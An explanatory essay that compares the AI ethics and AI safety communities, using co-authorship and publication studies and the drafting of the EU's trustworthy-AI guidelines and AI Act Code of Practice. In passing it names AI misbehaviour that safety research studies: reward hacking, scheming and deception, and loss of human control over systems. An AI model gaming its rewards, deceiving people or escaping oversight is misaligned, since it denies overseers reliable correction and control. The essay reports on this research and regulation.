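# Does the division between AI ethics and AI safety exist outside the United States and Britain?

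## The two camps in the United States and Britain

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy about the harm that artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work on discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. People in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from very capable systems. Such harm could come from misuse or from loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. The field's most extreme concern is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction.

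In the United States and Britain, commentators often describe AI ethics and AI safety as camps. A camp here means a community with its own people, institutions, funders and vocabulary that treats another such community as a rival. Finding out whether the same camps exist in continental Europe, China or Latin America requires a fairly exact idea of the English-speaking case, where the evidence is messier than the usual account.

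AI ethics and AI safety have different origins. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026), a paper on how AI research treats anti-Black racism, traces AI ethics to studies of systems already in use, such as face-analysis software with unequal error rates and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Researchers in this tradition look for the cause of harm both in the software and in who built it, who uses it and on whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned that concern into an engineering programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its five problems is reward hacking, where a system earns a high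 score without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources one has, strongly influenced AI safety's priorities.

### How the quarrel became public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter also drew angry criticism from researchers who worked on AI risks, including those who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. (One of them, Timnit Gebru, lost her job at Google over the paper, as Silva recounts.) The critics complained that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and passed over harm that the AI industry was already doing, according to *Views on AI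 aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023).

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the statement that July, 70% agreed with it, which suggests that specialists disputed it more than the public did.

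The specialists did quarrel. When an interviewer asked Tegmark about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everybody is extinct, the other issues cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva cites both remarks as evidence that safety advocates rank racism below the dangers they care about, and that reading is hard to dispute for at least these two remarks.

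Bristow and colleagues collected each side's grievances. People in AI ethics accuse safety researchers of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and of forming a closed circle of highly educated, mostly white men. They also say that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products look powerful and distracting regulators from copyright, pay and privacy. Some trace the safety field's ideas to eugenics. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the risk of losing control of AI without sound arguments and resort to insults, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect" while ignoring what autonomous agents built on those models might do. Much of the bitterness is about resources. The ethics side believes that money and attention have shifted from its work to extinction risk, while some on the safety side deny that there is an imbalance.

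Roytburg and Miller reduce this division to two arguments. The "distraction argument" against AI safety is that focusing on unlikely future disasters takes talent and funding away from helping people whom AI harms now. The "scoping argument" against AI ethics is that demanding justice or inclusivity often gives an engineer nothing specific to change in a model. Someone can accept either argument and still believe the other side's problem is real, but both arguments make cooperation look like a waste of scarce time.

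### What the two fields publish

Research papers give a steadier picture of what the fields do from year to year than open letters, which attract the people who feel most strongly. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), the year they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts.

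The definitions account for part of that gap. Silva defined AI ethics as research on harm to people and groups, and did not count a mention of catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore be among the 89% of safety papers counted as mentioning no harm to people.

In the same study, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) deal with the subjects closest to the public fears: control of untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Nearly three quarters deal with interpretability (what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching a model to behave as people intend). The typical safety paper at a conference is therefore a technical study of a language model, which a reader who knew the field only from the extinction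 statement might not expect.

### Who writes with whom

To study researchers who write about AI safety and AI ethics, Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

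Each paper's score is the share of its matching keywords that come from the safety list. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between means mixed. Roytburg and Miller also scored each author, using all of that author's papers together. For the network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%.

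Whether 83.1% is high depends on what chance alone would produce. If authors picked their partners without regard to field, and safety researchers held a share *p* of all the ends of ties and ethics researchers held the rest, the expected share of ties within either group would be *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With equal shares, that is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. With shares of 90% and 10%, it is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, which is close to the figure Roytburg and Miller found.

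The overall figure of 83.1% of ties within a group is meaningful because the two groups are close to equal in size. The study also reports that 73.5% of the ties involving a safety researcher stay within safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. These percentages imply that, of every 1,000 ties, about 469 are between two safety researchers, 362 are between two ethics researchers and 169 are between the groups. Safety researchers therefore hold 1,107 of the 2,000 ends of these ties, about 55%. If ties formed at random, 50.6% would be within a group and about 494 per 1,000 would be between the groups, roughly three times the actual number.

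However, some of that distance comes from how authors are labelled. An author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so writing together already makes their labels more likely to match. Taken strictly, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, because one paper cannot have two scores. The 169 crossing ties must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom the calculation placed on one side or the other. Such people make up 51% of authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller found that their result differed clearly from networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also breaks the link between labels and shared papers, so the comparison cannot remove this effect. The real preference for one's own side is probably weaker than the gap between 83.1% and 50.6% suggests.

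Their other findings are more modest than the abstract implies. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that a few brokers hold the fields together. But the share is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration has little to do with either field and comes from a few very busy authors who connect everyone. The share of author pairs connected within five steps of co-authorship is 16.9% for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, below the 21.5% that random labels would give. Yet it is only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, compared with 23.6% for two safety researchers, so only the safety side is tightly knit.

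The study also doesn't break down its results by country, which limits what it can show about the United States or Britain specifically. Roytburg and Miller presented it at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose founders meant to bring the two fields together. They say that even there, the call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

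### Confrontation, disengagement, coexistence and bridging

People who rarely write together may still read, attack or borrow from one another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways of dealing with the tension between AI ethics and AI safety.

Confrontation means a direct effort to discredit the other side. At best it exposes disputes over whose evidence counts and who gets to define "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and at worst it ends in accusations of bad faith. Disengagement means staying out of the argument, often with the stated aim of getting on with technical work. It spares people a divisive debate and may protect their funding, but it leaves each side's caricature of the other in place. In coexistence, the two groups share a conference or a standards meeting, state their priorities in turn and divide the work, with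 one handling fairness and the other alignment. This helps to build broad coalitions, but problems that need both kinds of expertise can be neglected. Bridging means mapping the disagreements openly and working together where the problems overlap, for example on a joint method for evaluating models.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 3,555 papers to see how common each is. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they drew the other half from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model rated each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it joins the two fields' concerns. Ratings of 3 and 4 count as high.

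| Mode | Engages with the other field | Joins both sets of concerns | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | high | low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | low | high | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | high | high | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, and the rest are classed as coexistence (72), bridging (59) or confrontation (32). Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field. 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety, while 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics.

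The large figure overstates disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions, because their ratings do not separate refusal from irrelevance. Somebody who writes about noisy training data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI research. The ratings are also rough. In a check on 272 papers, agreement was only moderate at first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for joining concerns, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments.

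The firmest result here is that open attacks are rare in peer-reviewed papers. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two communities argue on social media, at conferences, in preprints, in the press and through public wagers. Peer-reviewed papers would therefore be a poor place to look for the feud in any country.

### The objection that views are plural

Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is a caricature, and a harmful one, because people who often hear that they belong to a side may start to behave accordingly. They argue that opinions about AI vary along many lines. People disagree about how soon machines will do most paid work, whether the companies have too much power, whether releasing models openly is dangerous, and how much control anyone has over the course of technology. Positions on these questions may correlate with the two stereotypes, but plenty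 of people hold combinations that fit neither. Other groups include accelerationists who want faster development, open-source developers, security professionals, and people from what some call the majority world, the countries outside the rich West. Both the left and the right include people who believe in uncontrollable AI and people who don't.

In their 2024 conference abstract, Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety and AI ethics researchers as "two overlapping communities", which seems about right. The deepest disagreement they find is over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will make it possible to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers regard this as negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, or impossible. The two sides also differ in values, with safety research leaning towards benefiting the greatest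 number of people, including future generations, and ethics research towards helping those who carry the heaviest burdens today.

Their evidence comes largely from the press, blogs and social media, and they don't count how many people fit neither stereotype. Because the subject was so sensitive, they also withheld some of their references and thanked nobody by name. These precautions suggest that the conflict is more real than the paper's title implies.

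The network data make it hard to maintain that journalists invented the separation, since authors do mostly write with people who publish on similar subjects. But the data don't show what those authors believe. Someone who fears loss of control, distrusts the big companies and writes only with fairness specialists would count as an ethics author, and the unusual mixture of views would go unrecorded. The method also could not have found a third community, because it places every paper on a single line between ethics and safety. The keyword lists would also make the study harder to repeat abroad. "Trustworthy AI", the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, is on the ethics list, while "AI robustness" is on the safety list. A European paper that used both phrases would count as mixed, even if its authors had never thought of themselves as working across two fields.

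### Five signs of a camp division

A division between AI ethics and AI safety can have five signs, which should be checked separately because they need not occur together: separate concerns, separate people, separate institutions, separate funders and open quarrels. All five are present to some degree in the English-language case, but the quality of the evidence varies widely.

- Separate concerns: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions almost only in ethics papers, and catastrophic risk almost only in safety papers. But both fields work on interpretability, flawed benchmarks and weak governance.
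- Separate people: co-authors cluster by field, less sharply than the 83.1% figure suggests, and about half of the regular authors have published on both sides' topics.
- Separate institutions: AI ethics has its own conferences, and AI safety has its own laboratories and online forums. They share the large technical conferences, where Silva found 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers.
- Separate funders: this is the weakest of the five so far. The two sides accuse each other over money, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be a main driver of confrontation, but they left it outside their study.
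- Open quarrel: the letters and interviews of 2023 are proof enough.

A country can show some of these signs without the others. A government might assign discrimination to its data-protection authority and dangerous capabilities to a technical institute. The two offices would have separate concerns and quite possibly separate staff, but if they regard each other as colleagues with different jobs, they are not rival camps. Bristow and colleagues recommend this arrangement as a way of settling disputes over priorities. A fierce argument among people who share employers, funders and conferences would not amount to two camps either, because rival camps have to be communities that could each carry on without the other.

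### Comparing like with like

Comparisons between countries have to match government documents with government documents and activist communities with activist communities, because a mismatch can produce a false national difference. Officials who draft an AI strategy must satisfy several departments, companies and voters, and a text acceptable to all of them will usually mention both discrimination and severe danger. American and British officials work under the same pressures, so their texts probably combine the two sets of concerns as well. Comparing a European guideline with the pause letter and the replies to it will make Europe look united and America divided, but that contrast may only reflect the difference between a guideline and an open letter.

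Official texts differ in how much attention they give to AI ethics and AI safety, and these differences are worth measuring across governments. Silva argues that AI safety has moved political attention in the United States and abroad towards catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller see the split in international documents too. They find that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglects bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risk.

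The rule also applies to research papers, where attacks on the other field and talk of catastrophe are rare everywhere. Fewer than 1% of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated attack the other field, and little more than 1% of Silva's safety papers deal with the most alarming dangers. Someone who found neither feuds nor talk of catastrophe in another country's conference papers would have found roughly what these English-language samples contain.

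## Drafting Europe's guidelines for trustworthy AI

Official guidelines tend to look united even when their writers disagree, so the arguments behind a text can reveal more than the text itself. The European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from April 2019, are a good example because the writers published a draft in which they admitted what they could not agree on, and some later told journalists what had happened.

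The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Smuha, the group's coordinator, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it had to produce both ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines had no legal force, unlike the EU's later AI Act.

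### Who sat on the group

Half of the 52 members represented industry. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and three more from lobbying associations. Ten members came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were experts in ethics.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained to Klöver and Fanta that industry had too much influence in the group. The software company SAP, for example, was in effect represented three times, by one of its own AI experts, by the lobby association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

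The group did include people with very different views of catastrophic risk. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum had both worked on AI4People, a project whose five ethical principles the group adopted in its draft. Dignum later debated the danger of human extinction with Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who takes it seriously. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) cites that debate as a typical case of an AI ethicist dismissing the danger with weak arguments, though he admits that his sympathies are with the safety side.

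Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, is hard to place in either camp. He wanted the guidelines to rule out certain kinds of surveillance and to warn about machines that might one day become conscious or independent of people.

All these people shared a committee because the Commission brought them together, so their membership is only limited evidence that the division was absent in Europe. They could still have belonged to separate organisations with separate funders.

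### Discrimination and safety on one list

The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), says that trustworthy AI has three components. It should be lawful, ethical and robust, which means working reliably in the technical and social setting where people use it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had only two components, "ethical purpose", which covered both law and ethics, and technical robustness. The group included robustness, reasoning that people with good intentions can still do harm if they haven't mastered the technology.

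The group started from the fundamental rights that the EU Charter protects and worked towards practical instructions. One example in the draft begins with the right to human dignity. If every person has value, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. In practice, respecting autonomy means asking for informed consent, so a developer has to tell people enough about a system for them to decide whether to use it.

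The draft had five such principles: doing good, doing no harm, autonomy, justice and explicability, which covers both explaining a system's decisions and answering for them. AI4People had drawn them from several earlier sets of principles, including the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Europe's rights-based guidelines therefore drew indirectly on a safety organisation's work.

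The group derived requirements from the principles, ten in the draft and seven in the final text. Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists the final seven, which correspond roughly to the draft's headings as follows.

| Final requirement, April 2019 | Nearest headings in the December 2018 draft |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
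| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Environmental and societal wellbeing | No separate heading |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The list includes both technical safety and non-discrimination, and in the draft the group put the items in alphabetical order to stress that all were equally important. A company that followed the list would have to check its hiring software both for bias against women and for unreliable behaviour.

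How far this unites AI ethics with AI safety depends on what the group meant by safety. Some of the draft would be familiar to a safety engineer. Under human oversight, the group wrote that systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance, and that a system should keep behaving as intended when it gets less feedback. The second point is close to a problem in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 programme, which asked how to supervise a system when people can check only a little of its work. But none of the seven headings refers to catastrophe or loss of control. The list combines discrimination with the engineering side of AI safety, and the group dealt with the more alarming risks separately, with much less success.

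### From red lines to concerns

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification through facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

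All four subjects appear in the December draft, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The group added that it had not agreed on how far they were concerns at all, and that it might shorten or change the list. The wording under the heading is also milder than a ban:

- On identification, the group objected strongly only where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified it.
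- On citizen scoring, it warned of a danger to freedom and autonomy, especially where the scoring was disproportionate or had no stated purpose. For scoring in a limited area such as schools, it asked for openness and, ideally, a way to opt out.
- On hidden AI systems, it wanted people to know that they were dealing with a machine, or at least to be able to find out.
- On autonomous weapons, it supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position.

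The draft is inconsistent about scoring. A few pages earlier, in a passage on citizens' rights, the group had written that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which amounts to a red line even though the group didn't call it one.

According to Klöver and Fanta, the final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Developers should instead weigh the tensions between ethical principles and document the compromises they make. Metzinger blamed the many industry members who had pushed for the change. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Not everyone in industry opposed the red lines, though, since Bergmann had helped to draft them while working for a large company.

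Metzinger went too far when he concluded that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary from June 2019, quotes the final text, under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". Still, an absolute right is much less specific than a forbidden use. A company selling facial recognition can agree that dignity is absolute and claim that its cameras respect it, whereas a ban on facial recognition would prohibit the product regardless of that claim.

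### The passage on longer-term concerns

The most disputed part of the draft was a short passage on what might happen in the distant future. The group described it as "highly controversial" among its own members and asked the public for help. It gave three examples of developments that seemed very unlikely but could do great harm:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning systems that have experiences of their own. A footnote warns that such systems might suffer in large numbers, and that people might then owe them rights.
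- Artificial moral agents, which would reach moral judgments by themselves and act on them. This could make it harder to hold people responsible for what happened.
- Artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. Each generation might build a more powerful one, and human values could get lost on the way even if the original designers had been careful.

The argument for including these dangers was that it makes sense to put some resources into studying any event that is unlikely but could do very great damage. The group didn't ask anyone to put them ahead of discrimination or surveillance, which took up far more of the draft.

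Only the last example belongs to the core of AI safety. Suffering machines are a different worry, because the machines would be the victims. Someone could reject the passage for taking artificial consciousness seriously without objecting to research on keeping AI under control.

According to Klöver and Fanta, Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in the document. The article includes no response from either of them and doesn't specify which examples they objected to. It also reports that the section then disappeared completely, apart from a footnote saying that some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness or superintelligence as possible long-term risks and many others found this unrealistic. "Completely" is probably too strong, because the final text must have kept some mention of long-term risks for the footnote to be attached to.

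The cut disappointed the people who had wanted more. Häggström (2019) writes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he and Metzinger worked together on material for the guidelines towards the end of the drafting, and that none of it appeared in the final version.

This disagreement over speculative risk resembles the quarrel that became public in America and Britain four years later, but the people on both sides were philosophers and ethicists. Metzinger wanted AI ethics to include the distant future, and he didn't ask for a separate field.

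European campaigners have since taken positions in between. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the view of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions. The group takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to organise policy around superintelligence. It thinks that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence get too much attention while highly capable models already need governing.

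### "Ethics washing" and the replies

Metzinger criticized the guidelines as soon as they appeared, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best document on the subject anywhere in the world.

The rest was harsher. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and reliable technology just makes an untrustworthy company or government more effective at misconduct. He thought the talk of trust was really about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration. He also complained that the guidelines were vague and that their writers had ignored long-term risks.

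According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger told university leaders that month that "ethics washing" meant organising ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. There is some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group had broken off its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time. That gave companies a few more months without binding rules, whether or not anyone had planned it. The stronger charge, that ethics was a way of preventing legislation, seems less plausible now that the AI Act exists.

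The Commission does not seem to have answered Metzinger directly. In the accompanying communication, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019), it reported that stakeholders had generally welcomed the guidelines' practical nature. It was also open about the commercial purpose. According to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019), Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the Commission, presented ethical AI as a possible "competitive advantage for Europe". The group itself had written in the draft about using ethics to develop a distinctive European brand of AI.

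Metzinger supported that ambition. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German university magazine, he called the basic European idea exactly right and explained how trustworthy technology could set Europe apart from its American and Chinese competitors. But he objected to ethics without enforcement and wanted binding rules with democratic legitimacy. Pachl also thought voluntary guidelines were far too little.

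Others liked the guidelines for the same reason Metzinger and Pachl disliked them. Eline Chivot, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, welcomed them as an alternative to the EU's habit of regulating first, according to Fortune (2019). But she thought competing on ethics was a losing strategy and that pessimism about AI would turn people against using it. People who feared discrimination and people who feared superintelligence had no reason to oppose each other in this dispute, since both could want stricter rules than industry did.

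It is harder to tell which conflict was sharper inside the group. The only reported threat to resign was over long-term risk, and it came from people who worked on AI ethics. But the complaints that members took to the press were mostly about industry, and came largely from Metzinger and Pachl, who both wanted binding rules. An account from Digitaleurope might have been quite different.

The dispute with industry also continued beyond the guidelines. In 2020 the Commission proposed checks on AI products before they could go on sale, but only in high-risk sectors. Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, replied in an article published in English by Tagesspiegel Background as *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They liked the checks but feared that everything outside the high-risk sectors would escape them. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility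 for drafting the group's next task after the guidelines, its recommendations on policy and investment, and the preliminary talks had already become heated over whether Europe needed stricter laws at all.

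## Rights and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Metzinger and Pachl got the binding rules they wanted when the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The Act made the guidelines' combination of rights and technical safety part of European law. Under Article 1, its purpose is to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

The Act separates the two concerns more than the guidelines do, because it puts most of the protection for people's rights in different chapters from the duties for very capable models. In 2025 this led to a dispute over whether the makers of those models must always check them for discrimination. The dispute is the best evidence of rival ethics and safety camps in Brussels, though the rights groups directed much of their anger at industry.

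### Rules for systems and rules for models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A model is a trained program, and a system is a product built on one, such as a chatbot.

The strictest rule for AI systems bans certain practices, such as using purposefully deceptive techniques to manipulate people. High-risk systems are legal but must meet specific requirements, and some organisations that use them must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) describes the Article 27 procedure for this assessment in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes. The organisation makes the assessment before it starts using the system, updates it if something relevant changes, and notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

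Companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and become part of many products, have other duties. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. If a model has "systemic risk", four more duties follow from Article 55, which the drafters of the Code of Practice reproduced in their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024. The company must:

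- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose in the EU
- report serious incidents to the authorities
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

A general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among those in the class. It puts the lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

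National authorities oversee most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Officials who deal with an unfair high-risk system will therefore often work for a different body from those who deal with loss of control.

### A definition with two readings

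In Article 3(65), the European Union defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the companies that build on a model.

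The definition therefore includes fundamental rights. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, also lists the spread of discriminatory content as an example of a systemic risk, along with major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors.

Whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk depends on how the word "specific" is read. On a narrow reading, discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because even a simple program that ranks job applicants can discriminate. Help with designing a biological weapon might be specific to them. On a broader reading, the risk is large-scale discrimination, which is specific to very capable models because they end up in so many products that their biases can do harm on a scale no ordinary program could.

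Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. The dispute that followed supports this, since both sides relied on the same definition.

### Discrimination in four versions of the Code

The Act is fairly unclear about how a company should "assess and mitigate" systemic risk, so the AI Office appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary. Following it helps a company show that it complies with the law, but isn't conclusive proof.

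*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs report 427 submissions to the opening consultation, which closed in September 2024, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. None of the four working groups was devoted to fundamental rights. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three, chaired by Matthias Samwald, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means and reducing it through governance.

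*EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. The drafts and the final version treated the main risks as follows.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
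| Cyber offence | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory, if illegal | For possible selection | Not among the four compulsory risks |
| Privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not among the main risks | Companies must consider them | For possible selection | Not among the four compulsory risks |

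DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists six main risks in the first draft. The chairs later merged the sixth, the use of models to automate AI research, into loss of human oversight.

In the second draft, the chairs described two ways discrimination could become systemic. Many organisations might use the same model in important automated decisions, or developers might build products on a model and carry its illegal patterns of discrimination into all of them. The category excluded deliberate misuse, so it covered how a model tends to behave when people use it in good faith.

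The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, moved discrimination into an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". Privacy and sexual abuse material had already been in a lower tier, but signatories of the second draft would have promised to consider them.

### The chairs' reasons for keeping four risks

The chairs said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU's laws on digital services and markets.

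If existing law already covers discrimination better than it covers weapons or loss of control, it makes sense for a new code to start with those less-covered risks. Whether a model discriminates illegally often depends on what a customer does with it. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applications knows the applicants and the reasons for its decisions, while the model's maker usually knows neither. Data protection law, however, offers little help against a model that evades human control.

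The chairs also kept some protection for rights. Discriminatory bias stayed on a list of model tendencies that companies should treat as potential sources of systemic risk. Companies had to record which risks they had selected. According to the preamble, they remained legally responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risks even where the Code had gaps.

People in AI safety had reason to like the result. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker called the Code's classifications of dangerous capabilities and tendencies "pretty state-of-the-art". The speaker also compared the frameworks that signatories must write with those AI companies had already written for themselves under names such as "preparedness framework". The similarity was a practical advantage, because the companies would be extending a procedure they knew. It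 also meant that the Code adopted a format that already centred on severe misuse and loss of control.

### The objections and a withdrawal

Rights groups objected at once. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, told Euronews (2025) that the draft confirmed many people's fear that companies could choose whether to deal with "the most serious fundamental rights risks". In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), her organisation accused the chairs of reading into the Act a requirement that systemic risks arise directly from high-impact capabilities, even though lawmakers had named bias and discrimination among their examples of systemic risk.

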